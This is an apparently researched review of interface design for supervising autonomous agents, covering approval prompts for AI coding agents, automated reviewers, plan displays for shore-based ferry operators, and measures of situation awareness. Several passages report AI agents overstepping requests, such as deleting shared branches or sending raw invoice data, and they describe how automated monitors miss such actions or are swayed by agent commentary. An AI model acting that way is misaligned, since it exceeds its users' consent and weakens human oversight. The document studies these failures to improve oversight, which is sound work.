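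An agent can ask for approval less often if a single decision covers many actions. Yan tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and a second relied on an automated reviewer. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

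The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when participants approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, participants had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

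Fatigue alone doesn't easily explain this result, because the people who saw fewer prompts approved more of the wrong actions. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why. Setting the rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Their total time, including the time spent setting the rules, was not reliably lower either.

Approving a whole plan is another kind of grouping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists it among the alternatives to approving single actions, along with changing a proposed action and redirecting the agent during the work. It also describes an Amazon service that can either ask a user to confirm an action or hand it over so that the user can change its details first. Changing a detail, such as the guest list in an email, is often more useful than refusing the action.

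*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent interface with an "action guard", which requires the user's approval for some actions, depending on whether they can be undone. Developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling a page is always reversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges whether to ask.

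The middle category is the difficult one, because the same click can open a menu or pay a bill. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is much more serious if there is no recent backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action. For example, adding "no backup found" to the prompt "Delete 40 photos?" gives the user a reason to stop.

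**Automated review.** A separate model can check each action and refer only a few to the user. In the tester experiment, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so also requiring their approval would have added almost nothing under those conditions, raising the total blocked to 943.

Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went further than the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the check could be worse than having a person carefully review every action. The company made it the default for many users in August 2026, but still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

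The team can also prevent routine approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its automated reviewer, recommends expanding the sandbox to include folders the agent regularly needs and writing narrow rules for common commands. A rule that allows one program to run its tests is much safer than one that allows any Python program to run.

### When the plan and the actions differ

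Aircraft software can calculate a predicted path from the same data that will steer the aircraft. A language model instead generates its plan as text, and later generates each action from the plan, the user's instructions and whatever it has found since. This process does not guarantee that the actions will match the plan.

In He and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had a correct plan for the Japan trip but tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Approving the plan could not have prevented this error. About 6% of trips came out right when no one checked the assistant's actions, and about 23% did when participants could check each one.

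An agent can depart from its plan for a good reason, such as a hotel being full, but the plan on the screen is then out of date. Software can compare each action with the approved plan and mark additions with a message such as "Not in plan: change who can see this folder". A plan such as "organise the files" is too vague for this comparison, because almost any change to the files would fit it.

The agent's explanation of an action is generated text and can be persuasive, so Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary. When the company tried adding the commentary and tool results, the check became worse at catching actions that went too far. Human reviewers might be swayed in the same way, though the test did not involve them. A cautious design would show the command and its effect first, and label the explanation as the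 agent's account.

### Showing the pending action

If the stated plan is unreliable, a designer can build the display from the action about to run. Approval software can read the exact command, file and recipient without relying on the agent's description. It should tie the user's approval to those details, so that a change of recipient requires a new approval.

An approval request can show the exact command and still leave the user with little idea of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. One example is a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. For file changes, it is more useful to show which lines, files or folders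 will change than to show the command.

A precise description of an agent's next action can still leave out the reason it is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, but several steps earlier it copied the raw invoices into that file. The recipient is correct and the agent has permission to send files, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

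They tested four approval displays with 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
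| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the auditor, the last display includes the statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it. The user can check the statement by opening the events behind it. The display doesn't label the action as forbidden, so the user still has to compare the action with the original instruction.

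Most of the improvement came from adding information. The consequence statement's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

Participants had good reason to be suspicious, since half the requests were unsafe. People who see one dangerous request among hundreds will probably do worse, as Anthropic's testers did. The fuller displays also take too long to use for every request. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take more than six and a half hours to answer. Designers should therefore show consequence statements only for the few actions that could do lasting harm.

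The statement also depends on software that tracks where each file came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses a violation, the user sees a reassuring display, which may be worse than a bare prompt. When the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe, and the approval display should show that gap to the user.

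Another weakness is that an agent's permissions can allow actions that fall outside the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A display could show the request beside the action: "You asked: clean up old branches. This deletes 14 branches that your colleagues can also use."

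Approval displays show only the actions that trigger a request. Trębacz and colleagues note that their reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and a person answering prompts wouldn't see it either. So before anything leaves the sandbox, the user needs a summary of what the agent changed there, including changes that needed no permission.

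## Combining the three kinds of display in one interface

An operator on shore who supervises ten ferries may have to approve one ferry's route, check another's next turn and respond to a third's emergency stop within the same minute. Even if each display works well separately, the operator may lose time finding the right one, mistake one ferry for another, or act on a plan that has already changed. Most published designs for this situation are prototypes or concepts, so the advice on combining displays is based mainly on reasoning rather than experimental results.

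### What triggers each display

The software can open the plan display when a plan is ready for review, and show the next action at a set time before it starts. The emergency display is harder to trigger. Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, proposes a window that opens when the software controlling an uncrewed ship needs help. The window shows the situation, what the software intends to do and how to override it. A timer counts down to the operator's deadline, beside the action the ship will take if nobody answers. The ship may already have begun that action, so it still has a plan if the reply is slow or the radio link is lost.

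Porathe developed the idea at his desk during the pandemic, without consulting users. As he points out, its main weakness is that the window opens only if the software detects the problem, and helps only if the software diagnoses it correctly. The operator therefore needs a way to open the window by hand, for example when a passenger phones to report smoke.

Time estimates fluctuate, so a window that opens whenever a stop is less than 15 seconds away could flash on and off as the estimate moves between 14 and 16 seconds. Once open, it should stay open until the ferry has completed or cancelled the stop. It also needs its own area of the screen, because if it opened under the operator's pointer, a click meant to approve one ferry's route could cancel another's emergency stop.

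A change of display should not change who is in control without telling the operator. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of control: strategic, in which the operator instructs the whole fleet; tactical, in which the operator influences one vessel's decisions in the short term; and direct, in which the operator controls the vessel's functions. An operator who suddenly sees a forward camera view might think they are now steering. A permanent label such as "Ferry is steering" would prevent this kind of mode confusion.

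Designers can look for such problems before they build anything. *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a workshop that used a prototype interface to analyse one scenario, in which an autonomous ferry requests assistance from its operator. A team could analyse every change of display in the same way.

### Keeping the same action recognisable

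A turn may appear as a bend in a line on the plan map, a message in a list of ferries and an arrow on a camera picture. The operator has to recognise all three as the same turn. Using the same words in all three displays helps, especially if they include the ferry's number and a landmark, as in "Ferry 3: left at red buoy".

Operators often confuse directions when an interface shows both a map and a camera view. When a ferry heading south turns left, it moves towards the right-hand side of a map with north at the top, but towards the left of its forward camera view. Marking the same red buoy in both views lets the operator match them without mentally rotating the map.

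Yang (2026), in *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, gives each screen a fixed purpose. The left screen shows the fleet and which vessel needs attention. The right screen shows the selected event, the software's recommendation and a few commands, such as holding or stopping the ferry. Smaller screens show individual vessels but accept no commands, so the operator can give commands only on the right screen. Two people from the ferry project reviewed the prototype and found its overall logic understandable, but nobody has tested it in operation.

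### Marking and removing stale intent

A displayed intention can become out of date because the agent has replanned, or because the radio link has failed and the screen no longer receives updates. An agent can also drift away from a plan it hasn't changed. These cases need different messages, because the operator knows the new plan when the agent has replanned but not when the link has failed.

When replanning cancels an action, the interface should replace the old message with a short cancellation notice and keep it visible until the operator acknowledges it, because an operator who saw the old message may still be acting on it. If the software numbers each version of the plan, it can check that every screen is showing the latest one.

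When contact with the ship fails, the display should show the age of the last report and stop presenting the path as current, because a ferry travelling at 10 knots covers 51 metres in ten seconds. Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's software on shore, fed with the same data, to estimate what the ship is doing during a short interruption. He expects the estimate to become obsolete soon, so the screen should label it "estimated" and remove it after a set time.

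Software can detect drift by comparing the agent's position with its declared path. A specification for drone traffic from the standards organisation ASTM covers checking whether flights conform to their "operational intent" and awareness of those that don't. It is written for traffic services, but a supervisor's screen could use the same comparison to show "Ferry 3: 40 m off planned path".

### Ranking several agents for attention

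*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes interviews in which experts imagined being a captain responsible for ten ferries when one developed a problem. Even without problems, ten ferries produce many messages. Suppose each makes an 11-minute trip with four turns, and the display announces every turn 90 seconds ahead. With all ten under way, a new announcement would appear about every 16 seconds, and five or six would be on screen at any time. Routine turns therefore have to appear without sounds or pop-up windows.

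One way to rank the rest is by how long the operator can leave them:

**time to spare = time left to act − time the operator needs**

A route that needs approval within eight minutes and takes three to review leaves five minutes to spare. A turn 70 seconds away that takes 10 seconds to check leaves one minute. A stop 15 seconds away that takes 12 seconds to judge leaves only three seconds, so it goes to the top.

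Ranking the ferries by urgency alone can put them in the wrong order. If Ferry 7 is about to stop safely for driftwood, it needs no help, however little time remains. Ferry 2 may have a minute to spare but need help because it can't predict whether some swimmers will leave its path. The ranking should also depend on what will happen if the operator does nothing. Keeping the ferries in a fixed order on the screen and moving a priority marker between them is better than re-sorting the list, which could cause the operator to click the wrong ferry.

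Two emergencies will sometimes overlap. If each of the ten ferries makes an automatic stop every two hours on average, at random times, about one stop warning in 27 will overlap with another. Overlaps could be much more common in practice, since fog or a software fault may affect several ferries together. The interface needs room for two warnings, and each ferry has to be able to stop safely without a response from the operator.

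### Fixed, selectable and adaptive content

A designer also has to decide who controls the amount of detail.

| Content | Advantage | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the designer | Operators learn where everything is and notice when something is missing | Too much detail in an emergency, or too little during a review |
| Selected by the operator | People who don't need the detail can leave it out | The operator has to realise that they need it, then spend time asking |
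| Adapted by the system | The screen becomes simpler without any effort from the operator | The operator may not know what the system has hidden |

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues compared the first two in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). They used the vehicle-selection task from the plan-approval experiments, with software whose advice was right on 80% of missions. Each student completed 50 missions with little of the software's reasoning displayed, 50 with much more, and 50 in which they chose between the two. The researchers expected that students who asked for the reasons would study them more carefully and so use the advice more accurately.

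In the first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before choosing a display. They chose the fuller display on 39% of missions, usually the ones they considered harder. Raising the financial penalty for a mistake made no reliable difference to their choices. In the second experiment, 88 students started each of these missions with the simpler display and could add the reasoning at any time. They added it on 43% of missions, but 21 students never did.

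People were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose the display than when either display was fixed. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the right advice when they could choose, compared with 88% with the simpler display and 92% with the fuller one. They did not reject more of the wrong advice. They also reported a heavier workload when they had to choose, but not in the second experiment.

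The comparison was not an ideal test, because the fixed fuller display did not reliably improve overall sensitivity over the simpler one either. If the extra information helped little, choosing when to see it could hardly help more. However, when Tatasciore and colleagues combined these experiments with four earlier ones, the fixed fuller display improved accuracy and speed on average. As in the plan-approval experiment, the gain came only from participants accepting correct advice more often. Participants were also novices with no other work to do, so the experiments don't show whether busy experts would choose better.

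Letting operators choose what information to see may still save time. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people who requested information as they needed it decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate. A sensible compromise is to show whatever the decision depends on by default and let operators request only the supporting detail.

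Neerincx and colleagues recommend "dosed" information, which adapts to the situation and the time available. They mention interfaces that respond to the user's state of attention, and advance agreements about when an agent will report to its human partners. They based their guidelines on a literature review and expert workshops, and didn't compare adaptive displays with fixed ones.

Agreeing beforehand when the display will change seems safer than having the system guess how busy the operator is. If the wind reading disappears because the software has judged the operator to be overloaded, they may think that the sensor has failed or that the wind no longer matters. They can learn what its absence means if it always disappears when a stop is 15 seconds away.

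### What to move out of the busy period

Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) propose in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* that information about an agent be spread over training, the briefing before a task, the task and the review afterwards. In training, operators learn what the agent is for and how it works. The briefing explains how it will approach that day's task and conditions. Operators who already understand this should need less explanation while they are busy with the task.

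One example is a system that defends a base against small drones and is sometimes allowed to act without approval. This can confuse operators who don't know when it is allowed. Training and the briefing could cover the rules, so that the live display only has to show which action is currently authorised. Afterwards, the operator can replay the event and see which rule applied.

A ferry operator should learn the rule "stop if a boat blocks the path and there is no safe way round" in training, and the day's exceptions, such as a rowing race, in the briefing. The operator doesn't need a record of the obstacle, the ferry's speed and the manoeuvres it rejected until the review. The rules should be the same for every ferry, because an operator won't reliably remember ten different sets in an emergency.

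Barber and colleagues propose an experiment with six groups. One would receive the extra information throughout, one would never receive it, and the others would each go without it in one of the four phases. They report no results, so the benefit of moving information is still untested. Some information can't be moved, because the operator needs it to do the task.

### A worked example: a ferry supervised from shore

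In this invented example, Ferry 3 is due to leave a city quay for an island at 14:00, travelling at 10 knots (5.1 metres a second). The company wants it to stay at least 100 metres from larger vessels. Its software offers two routes.

| | North route | South route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and time | 2.8 km, 9 minutes | 3.3 km, 11 minutes |
| Expected distance from anchored dredger | 120 m (90–150) | 260 m (230–290) |
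| Expected distance from outbound cargo ship | 400 m (300–500) | 210 m (120–300) |

The true distance should fall within each range nine times in ten. The north route is quicker but may pass too close to the dredger. The south route passes closer to the cargo ship, but its whole range of distances is above the limit.

The operator sees this comparison before departure, then a notice 90 seconds (about 460 metres) before a turn. If a boat blocks the way, a warning appears 15 seconds (about 77 metres) before the ferry starts an automatic stop.

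| | Plan before departure | Turn in 90 seconds | Automatic stop in 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Both routes, their times and passing distances, and the 100 m limit | The next action, where and when it will happen, and any departure from the approved route | What the ferry will do, when and why |
| Format | Both routes on one map, with the comparison beside it | One line in Ferry 3's row. On the map, the bend stands out against a faint line for the approved route | A banner, a camera picture with the boat outlined, and the stopping point on the map |
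| Wording | "South recommended. North may pass within 100 m of dredger" | "Ferry 3: left at red buoy, 90 s" | "Ferry 3: stopping in 15 s. Boat ahead" |
| Controls | "Approve south", "Approve north", "Stay at quay" | "Hold position" | "Stop now", "Keep going" |
| Sound | None at first. One chime if nobody has answered two minutes before departure | None for a routine turn | An alert tone, then a voice reading the banner |
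| Left out | Live camera picture, engine data, a combined score for each route | The rejected route and the reasons for the choice | Other manoeuvres, the stopping rule, sensor readings |

**Before departure.** *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes a similar comparison for an autonomous vessel. A table lists the course and speed of the chosen path and its alternatives at a future decision point, with the explanation for each directly beneath it. The ferry's warning about the dredger should likewise appear under the north route, so that it's clear which route it refers to.

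The camera picture and engine data don't help the operator choose between routes if the software has already confirmed that the ferry is fit to sail. A combined score would hide the choice between the dredger and the cargo ship. All three displays also leave out the software's confidence in its advice; *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no overall gain from showing it. If nobody approves a route, the ferry stays at the quay.

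**Before the turn.** Ninety seconds gives the operator time to finish another job, check the turn and hold the ferry if necessary. The reasons for choosing the south route appear only after a click, because the operator has already judged them. Porathe describes a similar panel for a ferry in Trondheim, which lists the steps of the crossing and shows that docking begins in 39 seconds.

His design also shows alternative manoeuvres when another vessel is approaching. A solid green line marks the ferry's intended path. Dashed green lines mark alternatives that obey the collision rules, yellow and red lines mark those that don't, and the operator can click on any of them. These choices could be useful a minute or more ahead, but they would be too many to compare in the 15 seconds before a stop.

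Porathe thinks that operators should make decisions one to ten minutes ahead and leave split-second ones to the software. The ferry therefore stops safely if nobody responds. The operator can override this with "Keep going" because stopping can be the wrong move, for instance when the software has mistaken a patch of foam for a boat and a ship is close behind. "Keep going" must be held down for a second, while "Stop now" needs a single press. The team still has to check with its own operators that even slow responses fit into the 15 seconds before the stop, and remove "Keep going" if they don't.

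The ferry can give this much warning only if it detects the boat early enough. If it slows at 0.3 m/s², it needs another 44 metres to stop after the 15 seconds. If it detected a stationary boat 150 metres ahead, it would stop about 29 metres short of it. If it detected the boat at only 80 metres, it would have to start braking in less than 1.5 seconds to keep the same gap. The display should then skip the countdown and show "Ferry 3: stopping now. Boat ahead".

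### When the ferry replans halfway

The operator approves the south route at 13:55. Halfway across, at about 14:05:20, Ferry 3 is 40 seconds from its left turn at the red buoy when a tug pulls out beyond the buoy. The software decides to carry straight on for another 200 metres and turn left behind the tug, which adds 250 metres to the trip.

| On the screen | Before replanning | After replanning |
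|---|---|---|
| Next action | "Ferry 3: left at red buoy, 40 s" | "Ferry 3 CHANGED: straight past red buoy, left behind tug, 79 s" |
| Map | A solid line turning at the buoy | A solid line for the new path. The old one is faint and dashed, with the label "approved 13:55" |
| Next close pass | Cargo ship, 210 m (120–300) | Tug, 150 m (110–190) |
| Arrival | 14:11 | 14:12 |
| Approval | "South route approved 13:55" | "Changed within agreed limits" |

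If the countdown simply jumped from 40 to 79, the operator might think the original turn was running late. So the display must show the word "CHANGED" and sound a single chime to signal a different action, and the notice stays until the operator acknowledges it.

The ferry can go ahead without asking because the operator has already approved any change that keeps it at least 100 metres from other vessels and delays it by less than two minutes. If the new path came within 80 metres of the tug, that approval would not cover it. The ferry should then hold its position, if it can do so safely, and show the new plan beside an alternative. Waiting gives the operator minutes to consider what would otherwise be an urgent decision.

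An operator may also send a command just as the plan changes. For example, the operator might press "Hold position" to prevent the turn at the buoy just as the software cancels that turn. The ferry should still hold position, since doing so is safe here under either plan. But if the operator presses "Approve" for a route that has just changed, the software should reject the command and show the new version. It can detect the mismatch if each approval includes the number of the plan that was on the screen. "Stop now" should work with any version of the plan.

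The operator may also have based other decisions on the old turn. If they held Ferry 5 at its quay to leave room, it may now be waiting unnecessarily or be in the way of the new path. Updating Ferry 3's line on the map doesn't make either problem obvious. The software should record why Ferry 5 is waiting and add a message to its row: "Held for Ferry 3's turn. That turn has changed."

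## Choosing what to measure

A test of the ferry company's new displays has to measure directly whether operators spot a route that passes too close to the dredger, expect the turn at the red buoy, and leave a safe automatic stop alone. Asking operators whether they like the displays wouldn't show this, and all three displays might score well. Ratings of workload, trust and awareness can help explain the test results, but they can't replace direct measurement.

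### Flaws caught and advice accepted

The most direct way to test a planning display is to put known flaws into some of the plans and count how many of the flaws people find. For example, one route might pass 80 metres from the dredger, and another might ignore the day's rowing race. The first route breaks a limit that the display can mark, but spotting the flaw in the second requires a fact that the planner doesn't have, so a display that helps with one may not help with the other.

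Operators should also have to say what is wrong with a plan they reject. An operator who rejects the 80-metre route because it looks slow hasn't found the flaw. The tester should score the plan the operator finally approves, in case the operator has replaced one bad route with another.

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) had observers time how long 12 air traffic control instructors took to correct planted mistakes. In two half-hour simulated sessions, people playing pilots and a fellow controller made these mistakes on cue, such as reading an instruction back wrongly. The mistakes came at least a minute apart, with none in the first or last two minutes. The measured time includes noticing, deciding and acting, so a slow correction doesn't show which of them caused the delay.

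Decision times mean little unless we also know what people decided. Tatasciore and colleagues averaged the times for correct decisions only, which keeps hasty mistakes from making a display look fast. It also helps to report times for correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, because quick acceptances dominate the average when most advice is right. A display that only gets people to agree faster can then appear to help them check the advice faster.

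### Sensitivity and bias in a worked example

The total number of correct decisions can also mislead. This invented example extends the earlier one, in which an operator reviews 100 recommended plans, of which 75 are right. With display A, the operator again accepts 60 of the right plans and 10 of the wrong ones. Since the operator also rejects the other 15 wrong plans, 75 decisions are correct. Accepting every plan without looking would give the same total.

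Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) from how inclined they are to agree whatever its quality (response bias). Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that people accept, and *F* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. Then

**sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

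**bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2**

A d′ of zero means that people accept wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means that they lean towards agreement.

With display A, *H* is 60 ÷ 75 = 0.80 and *F* is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.40. The *z* values are 0.842 and −0.253, so d′ is about 1.10 and c about −0.29. With display B, people accept 69 of the 75 right recommendations and still accept 10 of the 25 wrong ones. *H* rises to 0.92 (*z* = 1.405), so d′ rises to 1.66 and c falls to −0.58. The table also includes a third display.

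| Display | Right advice accepted, out of 75 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 25 | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 75 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| B | 69 | 10 | 84 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Sensitivity is about 50% higher with B than with A, yet people catch 15 of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display. Display B is useful if rejecting good plans causes delays, but it doesn't help a company stop more bad plans.

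Displays B and C have almost the same d′, but with C people accept half as many wrong recommendations and reject nine more right ones. C therefore does less harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which seems likely when the wrong recommendation would take passengers close to a dredger.

A lean towards agreement isn't always a fault. If both errors are equally harmful, the value of c that gives the most correct decisions here is

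**best c = ln(25 ÷ 75) ÷ d′**

For display B the best value of c is −0.66, so people using it agree slightly less readily than they should. If accepting a wrong plan is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the best value is zero, and they agree too readily. The team has to decide how harmful each error is before it can judge whether c is too high or too low.

The formulas don't work when someone accepts every recommendation, because *z*(1) is infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues used a standard correction, which replaces a share of 1 with (*n* − 0.5) ÷ *n* and a share of 0 with 0.5 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of right or wrong recommendations. Because this example has more right recommendations than wrong ones, someone who accepts all 100 would get a corrected d′ of 0.42 without having told right from wrong. Reporting the raw counts beside d′ lets readers see such cases.

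### Predicting the next action, and how early

To measure near-term anticipation, the tester can pause the simulation 60, 30 and 10 seconds before a ferry acts, hide the screen, and ask the operator what the ferry will do next. The result is the share of correct predictions at each lead time. If the operator needs 20 seconds to hold another ferry at its quay, a correct prediction at 10 seconds comes too late to count.

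The tester can let people answer as soon as they are sure, as Dragan and Srinivasa did by having viewers stop a video. The tester then has to measure accuracy as well as speed, because anyone can answer early by guessing.

Guessing is a problem at fixed times too. If the ferry follows its approved route nine times in ten, a person who always answers "as planned" will be right 90% of the time. A test therefore needs some departures from the plan, scored separately. It should also count unnecessary interventions, because an operator may predict a turn correctly and still stop it for no good reason.

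### Questions with the screen hidden

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) extends this method to everything an operator needs to know. The tester freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays, and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The answers are right or wrong, so operators don't have to judge their own awareness.

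Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies, and recommend SAGAT as current best practice if testers follow its procedure:

- Give people three to five practice trials.
- Wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, and leave three to six minutes between freezes.
- Use at least two or three freezes per scenario, each lasting no more than two minutes.
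- Ask about 10 to 15 questions per freeze, covering perception, comprehension and projection.
- Keep the scores for the three levels separate.

Researchers sometimes combine answers to different kinds of questions into one score. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a flight-simulator test with 38 questions at six preset freezes, scored by the total number of correct answers. A total like that could easily hide the benefit of an intent display, because it would mix better answers about the next turn with answers about altitude and speed.

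Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reports a "sensitivity" of 94% for SAGAT. This is the percentage of studies in which SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect, and it is unrelated to d′. According to Moens and colleagues, the 94% comes from 64 studies that used the method as intended, and the figure for all 152 studies was 85.5%. They also note that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although those cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Published studies may also have had better questions than a design team would write.

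SAGAT can also underrate an intent display. If Ferry 3's row always shows its next turn, the operator has no need to memorise it and may fail a question about it once the screen goes blank. Asking whether two ferries will cross can also prompt an operator to start watching for crossings. Researchers haven't settled how much SAGAT changes the awareness it measures.

### Questions with the screen visible

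In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on while testers ask the operator questions and time each answer. A fast answer shows that the operator either knew the fact or knew where to find it. Durso and colleagues asked their questions over a telephone line that also carried controllers' ordinary incoming calls. Testers often ask first whether the operator is ready, and treat the delay before the operator says yes as a sign of workload.

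SPAM suits information that an operator can safely look up when needed, such as a ferry's arrival time. It is less suitable for something they must notice unprompted, because the question tells them what to look for. SAGAT is better for finding out whether an operator has realised that two ferries will meet.

Live questions also interrupt the work. Moens and colleagues describe a review in which SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while SAGAT did neither in any of 11. When people can postpone a question until a quiet moment, SPAM also misses the busiest periods, which often matter most. Endsley's sensitivity figure for SPAM was only 64%. Its main advantage is that a team can use it on a real ferry, where the operation can't be frozen.

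With either method, the questions should come from the decisions that the display supports. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* describes one way to do this for SPAM. Before writing the questions, the researchers broke the controllers' work into steps and labelled each step as perceiving, understanding or predicting.

For an intent display, most of the questions should be about the future. Durso and colleagues measured controllers' efficiency by counting the control actions remaining at the end of each session, with fewer being better. Controllers who did well on questions about the future had fewer actions remaining, while those who did well on questions about the present had more. The researchers suggest that controllers who pay too much attention to the present may neglect the future. This result could be due to chance, because the study had 12 participants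 and a lenient threshold for including factors in the analysis. However, it fits an earlier study of chess players by Durso's group, in which questions about the current game separated good players from novices, but only questions about its future separated masters from intermediate players.

### Why awareness can't replace performance

People who know more about a situation tend to handle it better, but the link is weaker than some summaries suggest. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) re-examined 38 of the papers in Endsley's review. Endsley had averaged only the correlations between awareness and performance that were statistically significant or close to it, and got 0.46, which would mean that awareness accounts for about 21% of the variation in performance. When they included all 241 reported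 correlations, the average fell to 0.29, or about 8% of the variation.

Endsley also gave a paper the full score for predicting performance if one of its correlations was significant, even if nine others weren't. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that a typical study, with 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, has a 41% chance of finding a given correlation significant. If the study tests three independent correlations, the chance that at least one is significant is about 79%, so a nearly full score across the whole literature would be unsurprising.

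The lower figure is also uncertain. Ten of the papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, and Bakdash and colleagues kept them to make the comparison fair. Still, either correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. A display that raises awareness scores may not improve what people do, so the team has to measure both.

### Self-ratings and eye movements

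In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness. In the version that Durso and colleagues used, participants marked four lines to show how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had available, how well they understood the situation, and how aware of it they were. The questions suit almost any job and take a minute or two to answer.

Self-ratings of awareness are limited because people can't report what they have missed. Most studies that Moens and colleagues discuss found no significant correlation between SART, a self-rating scale, and either SAGAT or SPAM, which ask people questions about the situation. SART scores correlate with workload, and self-rated awareness correlates with confidence. The result of the task can also bias self-ratings, because people who happened to do well may conclude that they knew what was going on.

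Operators' confidence is worth measuring as well as their accuracy. An operator who is certain that a ferry will turn left when it is about to go straight on is more likely to act wrongly than one who is unsure. The tester can ask "How sure are you?" after each prediction and look for wrong predictions that the operator was sure about.

Eye tracking shows where people look and for how long. It can time the first glance at a warning, so it is one of the few ways to measure noticing separately from the rest of the time budget. Li and colleagues report that gaze correlates strongly with SAGAT and SART scores in studies of collaborative manufacturing. Other evidence is weaker. Moens and colleagues report that four of ten studies comparing eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. That criterion is easy to meet, since a study can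 test many such measures.

Eye tracking can show that someone looked at a message, but not that they understood it, as with the airline pilots and their mode labels. A long look can mean either careful checking or confusion. Lighting, glasses and pupil colour can also affect the recordings. A team should therefore use eye tracking to explain a missed prediction, not to show that someone predicted correctly.

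### Responses within seconds

For an immediate response, the primary measure is the share of events in which the person does the right thing, which is sometimes nothing, before the decision window closes. A test of the ferry's stop warning needs some events that call for "Stop now", some that call for "Keep going", and some in which the ferry is already doing the right thing. If every event required a button press, the test would favour a display that made people press buttons.

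Average response times are as misleading here as they are in a time budget. Suppose the operator has four seconds to respond. With one display, all 20 responses take 3 seconds. With another, 17 take 2 seconds and three take 7. The second display has the better average, 2.75 seconds, but three responses come too late. The tester should report the share of responses made in time and a high percentile, such as the time within which 95% of people respond.

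People who never respond have no response time, so a tester might leave them out of the average. If those three operators had done nothing, leaving them out would lower the average to 2 seconds, and the display would look better because people had failed to use it. The tester should count each of them as a failure to respond in time.

Safety calculations have often ignored how much response times vary. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* notes that a safety panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization historically used conservative fixed values in its collision-risk models, such as 30 seconds for a pilot to react to a critical instruction from a controller. Researchers can now measure more of these delays in real traffic by matching radio recordings to flight paths. A fixed value may be conservative enough for a risk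 model, but it can't show whether a new display speeds up the slowest responses.

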